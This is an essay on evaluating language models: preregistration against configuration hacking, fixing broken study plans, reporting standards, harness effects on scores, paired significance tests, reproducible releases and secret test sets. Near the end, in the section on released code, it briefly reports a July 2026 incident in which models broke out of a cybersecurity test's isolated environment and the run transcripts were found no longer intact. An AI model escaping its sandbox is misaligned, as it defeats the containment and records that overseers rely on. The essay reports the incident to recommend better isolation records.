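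They tried 11 configurations on 20 models from four companies. Some configurations contained leading hints, while others changed the temperature or presented ten items at once. A configuration counted as a hack if the model labeled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or chose the second day at least 53% of the time. The researchers then checked whether each hack also worked on the next model released:

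| Task | Hacks | Failed on the next model | Share blocked | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 23 | 17 | 73.9% | 53.5–87.5% |
| Food diaries | 44 | 32 | 72.7% | 58.2–83.7% |

Leech et al. also followed their own advice by registering an experiment on March 25, 2026, six days before xAI released the first eligible model, Grok 4.20. Seven hacks had worked on the previous model, but six of them failed on Grok 4.20.

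In the diary task, 27% of hacks carried over to the next model, but about 24% of all usable combinations of model and configuration were hacks anyway. A configuration that worked on one model was therefore hardly more likely than any other to work on the next, and the researcher would have gained almost nothing by searching for it. In the review task, 26% of hacks carried over, compared with 12% of combinations that were hacks overall, so some configurations did have a lasting effect.

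The thresholds are lenient, though. Thomas and colleagues calculate that a result in the diary task must reach 59% to be statistically significant, and only two of the 44 hacks did, so the experiment mostly tests small shifts. A prompt biased enough to produce a significant false result might carry over more often.

A determined researcher could also choose the configuration more cleverly, for example by registering the one that had worked on the most models so far. Thomas and colleagues tried two such strategies, and the protocol still blocked at least 60% of hacks. It blocked at least half when they looked at one company's models at a time, but those samples were small. In a simulation that added real effects to the diary data, testing on the next model detected them about as often as retesting on the same model.

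Waiting for a newer model isn't enough on its own. Four of the six models released after the registration still had at least one hack, and Grok 4.20 had five across the two tasks. Someone who was free to search could have found them. Committing to an analysis in advance prevents that search, and the delay is fairly short, with a median wait of about ten days for a new model.

The same approach should work for a claim that some prompting method improves language models in general. It doesn't help much with a company's claim about its own new model, because the company can test that model privately before anyone else can.

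### Is it worth it in language research?

Van Miltenburg and colleagues want preregistration mainly so that readers can tell confirmatory research, which tests a hypothesis, from exploratory research, which looks for one. They also favor registered reports, so that a study's chance of publication doesn't depend on its result. Søgaard and colleagues respond with a dialogue between two fictional philosophers and conclude that preregistration should be mandatory for only some NLP research.

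One of their objections is that much good work in the field begins with curiosity about a model. They mention a study of how a multilingual model transfers knowledge between languages, whose results the researchers could hardly have predicted. Exploratory work doesn't need to be registered, but if registration becomes a mark of quality, supervisors may steer students toward safe hypotheses. How serious this is depends on whether reviewers would still respect openly exploratory work, and there is no evidence on that yet.

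They also point out that most NLP papers reuse existing datasets, so researchers often know the data before they register. This seems to me the most serious practical problem. Committing to a future model solves only part of it, because the researcher still knows the questions. Creating new test data would solve more of it, but would take more work.

Negative results are also harder to establish than positive ones. A researcher can show that a technique can help by finding one setting in which it does, but would have to try it in every reasonable setting to show that it doesn't. Søgaard and colleagues suggest that this may be why so few negative results appear. If so, accepting papers in advance would produce many that show only that one version of an idea failed once. Such papers could still save other people from repeating the failure, which is what the NeurIPS organizers wanted.

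The remaining objections are more speculative. Researchers might rush to register ideas to claim them, or become so attached to a public prediction that they try harder to make it come true, but Søgaard and colleagues offer no data for either. They assume that plans go through peer review, and several of their concerns, such as the burden on reviewers, apply only to plans that do. Recording the plan in a dated private file avoids most of these concerns.

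Søgaard and colleagues propose requiring preregistration only for confirmatory work where a false result could do real harm, such as medical or legal applications. Elsewhere, they think mistakes do little harm because other researchers can quickly repeat the work. This is reasonable for a small experiment with open code, but less convincing for very large models, which few people can afford to retrain. Søgaard and colleagues accept that these models may be an exception.

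### When the plan turns out to be broken

Even a careful plan may not survive contact with the software. Chen, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Patching the Protocol*, describe three preregistered simulation studies in which a language model proposed rules and a program checked them. Each plan needed one repair:

- In a study of factory scheduling, the program crashed after 37 pairs of problems because one problem had no workable schedule. The plan already said to replace such problems, but the code did so only for the training problems. The team fixed the code and kept the earlier data, with a check that anyone can rerun to confirm that those 37 pairs were unaffected.
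- In a study of payment schemes, 20 workers each needed at least 3 units of pay, but the budget was 50. No scheme could have passed. A trial run exposed this before data collection, and the team raised the budget to 100. Otherwise it might have concluded that language models can't design payment schemes.
- In a study of task assignment, each scoring run altered the data for the next one, so every rule got the same score. The program didn't crash, and without a trial run the team could have collected a full set of plausible but worthless numbers. It fixed the code and also changed the number of tasks and their deadlines, because the original values made the test uninformative.

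Chen and colleagues recommend a log that researchers can add to but never edit. Each entry should record what was wrong, whether data already existed, and how a reader can check that the repair didn't affect those data. They also throw away the results of trial runs, and forbid any change to the success criteria or the scoring once a study has data.

Chen and colleagues report that none of the repairs changed a criterion, a threshold or the scoring rule, but this depends partly on what counts as a change. The repair to the payment study also let simulated workers refuse a bad deal, which changed the welfare figures that the main criterion compares. The team made that change before collecting data, so the results couldn't have influenced it. But they chose the new budget and task numbers by their own judgment, and they admit that their checklist doesn't yet control such choices.

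## Reporting results and releasing the evaluation code

Readers of a published score usually can't tell how it was produced. Anthropic explains in *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) that when it calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means the model did better on a set of tests someone built. To judge such a claim, readers need to know what the tests were and how the company ran them.

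### What to put in the report

A good report lets a reader judge the score and lets another team repeat the test. It should include:

- The exact model version, and which safeguards were active. A model that refuses dangerous questions can look as if it doesn't know the answers.
- The evaluation harness and its version, the prompts word for word, and the scoring rule. If a language model did the grading, readers also need to know which one, and whether anyone compared its grades with those of people.
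- The elicitation budget. Angulo and colleagues count this as complete only if the report names a harness that readers can look up, its version, the budget itself, the number of attempts, and how several attempts became one result. Ten attempts with a majority vote are a much harder test than ten attempts of which any one may succeed.
- The baselines, with the tuning each one got, and human scores where they make sense.
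- The contamination checks. Angulo and colleagues want an entry for each of their five routes, and they accept "unknown", because an outsider usually can't inspect a commercial model's training data.
- The number of runs, including failed ones, and the uncertainty of the result.

Human scores can change how readers interpret a model's result. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with earlier Gemini models on six tests of chemistry and biology. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, added scores from human experts and found that Gemini was ahead on three tests and plausibly level on the other three. The comparison favours Gemini on at least one test, because the experts had taken a harder version.

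### How much the harness matters

In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, but only 70.3% with the standard one. The figures come from ARC Prize, as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). The higher score is better evidence of what the model can do with suitable support, while the standard score is better for comparing it with other models on the same setup. Comparing Astra's 100% with a rival's standard score would repeat the questionable practice of tuning one's own method and neglecting the baseline.

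Large gaps also appear in much simpler tests. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) mentions that LLaMA 65B, an older language model, has published scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, because the evaluations used different harnesses.

The way a test is set up can hide a model's improvement. OpenAI reported that its models o1 and o3 both scored 59% on a virology test that asked for one correct answer per question. Reed and colleagues point out that when the test's makers asked for all the correct answers, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The makers published this version, which they recommend, after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI can hardly be blamed for not using it. But someone who read only OpenAI's report might have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at virology.

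Even the name of a metric can be ambiguous. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. It equals e^(L/N), where L is the model's total prediction loss and N is the length of the text. From the same Llama-2-7B predictions, Batzner and colleagues got a perplexity of 5.47 when they counted length in tokens (the chunks of text that a model processes) and 8.79 when they counted it in words.

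For agents, the harness includes the scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and manages its steps. Using the same scaffold for every model makes a comparison uniform, but it can still favor some models. On CORE-Bench Hard, a test of reproducing published research, switching from the CORE-Agent scaffold to Claude Code cut costs for both Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, but it substantially raised one model's accuracy and lowered the other's.

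### Is the lead real?

Suppose two models take the same 400-question test. Model A gets 280 right (70%) and model B gets 264 (66%). Both are right on 240 questions, A alone is right on 40, B alone on 24, and both are wrong on 96.

A's lead is (40 − 24)/400, or 4 percentage points. Because the models answered the same questions, the standard error of the lead depends on the questions where they differ:

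√{[(40 + 24)/400 − 0.04²]/400} ≈ 0.020

Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 3.9 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.1 to 7.9.

If an analyst treats the two scores as coming from independent samples, the standard error becomes:

√[(0.70 × 0.30 + 0.66 × 0.34)/400] ≈ 0.033

The margin is then about 6.5 points, and the interval runs from −2.5 to 10.5. This interval is too wide because the formula allows for the chance that one model was given easier questions than the other, which can't happen when both take the same test.

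Even the paired result is borderline. If the models were equally good, each of the 64 questions that only one of them got right would be like a coin toss, and a split of at least 40 to 24 in either direction would happen about 6% of the time. That is enough evidence to favor A, but not enough to claim that A is better.

Readers can't do the paired calculation from the scores of 70% and 66% alone. The report has to give the counts of 40 and 24, or the result on each question. Batzner and colleagues' format for sharing results has an optional file for answers and scores on individual questions, which would be enough.

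The right interval also depends on what the score is supposed to describe. NIST's *New Report*, which introduced its guide AI 800-3 in February 2026, distinguishes accuracy on the questions in the benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Repeating the test helps a lot with the first and much less with the second. Suppose a model averages 70% on 400 questions, with a variance of 0.16 between questions and 0.05 between attempts at the same question. These are the standard errors in percentage points:

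| Runs per question | Accuracy on this benchmark | Accuracy on similar questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 2.0 |

A team that ran the test ten times could truthfully report an error of 0.4 points, but many readers would assume that figure also covers similar questions. The team therefore has to state whether it is reporting accuracy on the benchmark or on the wider population of similar questions. NIST found that some pairs of models may differ significantly on the benchmark but not on the wider population.

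Two models can also have the same average and behave differently. In an example from NIST, a set of models averaged roughly 83% on each of two tasks. On word problems about small tables, a model tended to get a given question either right every time or wrong every time. On questions about logical validity, it was more likely to change its answer between attempts. *NIST benchmark reliability*, a comment on another NIST draft, urges the agency to make testing aim at reliability as well as accuracy. That seems right for anyone who wants to use a model, since they often get only one attempt.

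### The standards and who checks them

Several groups have turned these requirements into standards. Kapoor, Narayanan and others published REFORMS, a checklist of 32 questions for scientists who use machine learning. NeurIPS has a checklist for submitted papers. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) wrote *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for companies' reports on whether their models contain dangerous knowledge of chemistry and biology. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies.

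Two newer projects collect results from many sources. Every Eval Ever, by Batzner and colleagues, is a shared database with a common format. *Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) combines that database with descriptions of the benchmarks and flags what's missing. NIST announced a draft called AI 800-2 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

| Standard | What it asks for | Who checks |
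|---|---|---|
| REFORMS | Details of a study's data, methods, leakage risks and uncertainty | The researchers, and any journal that asks for it |
| NeurIPS checklist | Whether the paper gives its settings, error bars, computing resources and code | Reviewers see the answers |
| STREAM | Test design, an example item, elicitation, human baselines, and what would refute the conclusion | Anyone, with a scoring guide; a third party vouches for secret details |
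| Evaluation Cards | Test settings, benchmark documentation, and who reported the score | Software flags gaps |
| Every Eval Ever | A machine-readable record of each run | Software checks the format |
| NIST AI 800-2 | Good practice in choosing, running and reporting benchmarks | Nobody, because it's voluntary |

Software can check thousands of records for empty fields, but it can't verify that the entries are true. Ghosh and colleagues deliberately give no grades or pass marks, because they want to make omissions visible and leave the judgment to readers. A conference has more power because it can reject a paper, but its reviewers can more easily see that a box is ticked than verify that the answer is true.

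NIST released its draft on January 30, 2026, and accepted comments until March 31. Announcements from NIST's AI center showed no final version by early December. The center had by then released another draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), about measuring how much AI improves what people can do. It is open for comment until February 22, 2027.

UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) also announced international guidance in July, on behalf of NAAIMES, a network of institutes from nine countries and the European Union. The guidance (NAAIMES, 2026) does not cover tests of agents and refers readers to other sources, including NIST's unfinished draft. This omission is unfortunate because agent tests have the most complicated harnesses.

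### What reports leave out

The best evidence on companies comes from Reed and colleagues, who checked OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google's on Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from spring 2025, against STREAM. Two analysts scored most of the tests separately, and the team settled disagreements and asked the companies for comments. Of the 23 criteria, 8 were fully met by at least one report on at least one test, and another 8 were at best partly met. No report met the remaining 7, which included giving an example question and giving full details of the elicitation.

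The counts for individual tests were lower than that best-case count. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one of its tests, and 8 of 22 on another. Anthropic's best was 11 of 23, and Google's was 5 of 19. STREAM didn't exist yet, so the companies couldn't have been following it. The comparison is old, and the three researchers had helped to write the standard they were applying. Still, the results suggest that companies could improve a lot just by copying each other's better habits. For example, Google gave confidence intervals for the virology test, while the other two gave human scores.

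Academic papers have reporting gaps too. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced language model benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, although the calculation takes a few minutes once someone has the data.

Angulo and colleagues' audit covered company reports, benchmark papers and outside evaluations. Of the 38 documents in the final analysis, 92% mentioned at least part of an elicitation budget but only 13% gave a full one, so the usual problem was an incomplete description. In one example from the coders' manual, a company says that the model had a single attempt but describes the harness only as its "standard internal evaluation stack", which nobody outside the company could look up.

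These percentages are less reliable than they look, because the two people who coded the documents often disagreed. On elicitation budgets, they gave the same code for 48% of the documents in the main round. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.10, where 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa can be low when nearly all documents get the same code, and a measure less sensitive to this gave 0.63. But much of the disagreement was about what counts as an identified harness, which determines whether a budget is complete. A different pair of coders could well have arrived at a figure other than 13%, though they are unlikely to have found most budgets complete.

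Ghosh and colleagues found a similar pattern in a much larger count. Of 50,461 combinations of a model, a benchmark and a metric, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting, such as the temperature or the token limit. In 180 cases where both the developer and an outsider had reported a score, outsiders supplied 16.6% of the basic settings and developers supplied none. The database may account for part of this, since some records come from leaderboards and a missing setting could be in the original paper, but a reader who sees only the leaderboard still wouldn't have it.

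Only 1.8% of model-benchmark pairs had scores from more than one party. In just over half of the 181 sets of scores that came from several organizations, the scores differed by more than Ghosh and colleagues' 5% threshold. The threshold does not account for sampling error, so some of these differences will be noise.

### Code that someone else can run

Released code contains the evaluation settings, so it should answer many of these questions, but even rerunning a public harness may not reproduce its published results. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on fourteen benchmarks from HELM, a harness with a public archive of results, and compared the scores question by question.

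On one benchmark, no comparison was possible because the same recipe had selected different test items after the order of the rows changed somewhere in the data-processing software. On another, the official answers from the model Pythia were blank and had scored zero, while the new run produced real answers with low scores. On a third, the scores agreed on about 92% of questions, which is consistent with the randomness in the models' answers. The archive didn't always contain enough information to explain a difference.

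Besides the main script, a useful release needs the prompts, the model settings, and the scripts that score the answers and produce the published table. It should fix the versions of the code and of every library it depends on, and list the test items so that nobody has to select them again. For an agent evaluation, it should also include the tools, starting files and time limits.

The release should also include the model's raw answers. Once a company withdraws an old model, nobody can repeat the run, but other researchers can still rescore the answers and look for mistakes. Reusing the answers also saves money. Batzner and colleagues estimate that repeating the runs in their database would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, not counting agent tests.

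None of this proves that the published number came from the published code. A team could tidy the code afterwards, or run it many times and report the best run. For the model in the table above, the best of twenty runs would be about 2 points too high on average. Two runs of the same code could easily differ by that much, so a lower score on a rerun is only weak evidence that the team reported its best run.

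A partial solution is to publish a hash of the code, settings and raw answers right after the run. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if the file does, so the team can't quietly replace files later. The hash doesn't show that the answers came from the model, but the company that serves the model could confirm this by digitally signing each answer together with the prompt and the model version. Signing would work well for outside researchers but badly for a company testing its own model, since it would be vouching for itself. Signatures also wouldn't reveal runs that the team left out, so it helps to register the number of runs beforehand.

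Logs can be unreliable when the model is a capable agent. Angulo and colleagues describe a July 2026 incident in which models broke out of the isolated environment of a cybersecurity test. The investigators found that the transcripts of the runs were no longer intact. For such tests, they recommend a separate record of whether the isolation held.

### Checking a test that has to stay secret

Releasing everything conflicts with keeping test answers away from the model. But Ghosh (2026) argues in *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation* that private methods, code and data make an evaluation harder for others to scrutinize or build on.

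Separating the harness from the questions resolves much of the conflict between openness and secrecy. Evaluators can usually publish the harness, along with a few sample questions that will never count toward a score. Outsiders can then run the whole procedure on the samples and find bugs in the prompts or the scoring. Reed and colleagues think even one example would help readers considerably while preserving many of the benefits of secrecy. They mention a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons in Anthropic's report. Readers couldn't tell whether these questions asked for simple facts or for planning. If an example is dangerous, the company can black out part of it.

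An outsider should test models on the private questions, as in NIST's testing program, which will report a measure of uncertainty with each score. If some details are too dangerous to publish, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the company show them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include that body's statement in its report.

The keeper can also allow paired comparisons without releasing any answers. For the two models above, it would only have to publish that A alone was right on 40 questions and B alone on 24. These counts reveal very little about any particular question, though a keeper should still limit how many counts it publishes.

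Mistakes in a test set are harder to find when only its keeper can read the questions. The keeper could publish a hash of the test set at the start and release the questions after retiring them. Other people would have to trust the keeper until the release, but could then confirm that these were the original questions, look for wrong reference answers and correct the old scores.

If the keeper runs only the standard harness, it may still underestimate a model that works better with another one, as Astra's two scores show. It could run both and publish both scores, but a harness supplied by the developer might copy the questions or send them elsewhere. Running everything on an isolated machine would prevent that, if the developer is willing to hand over the model.
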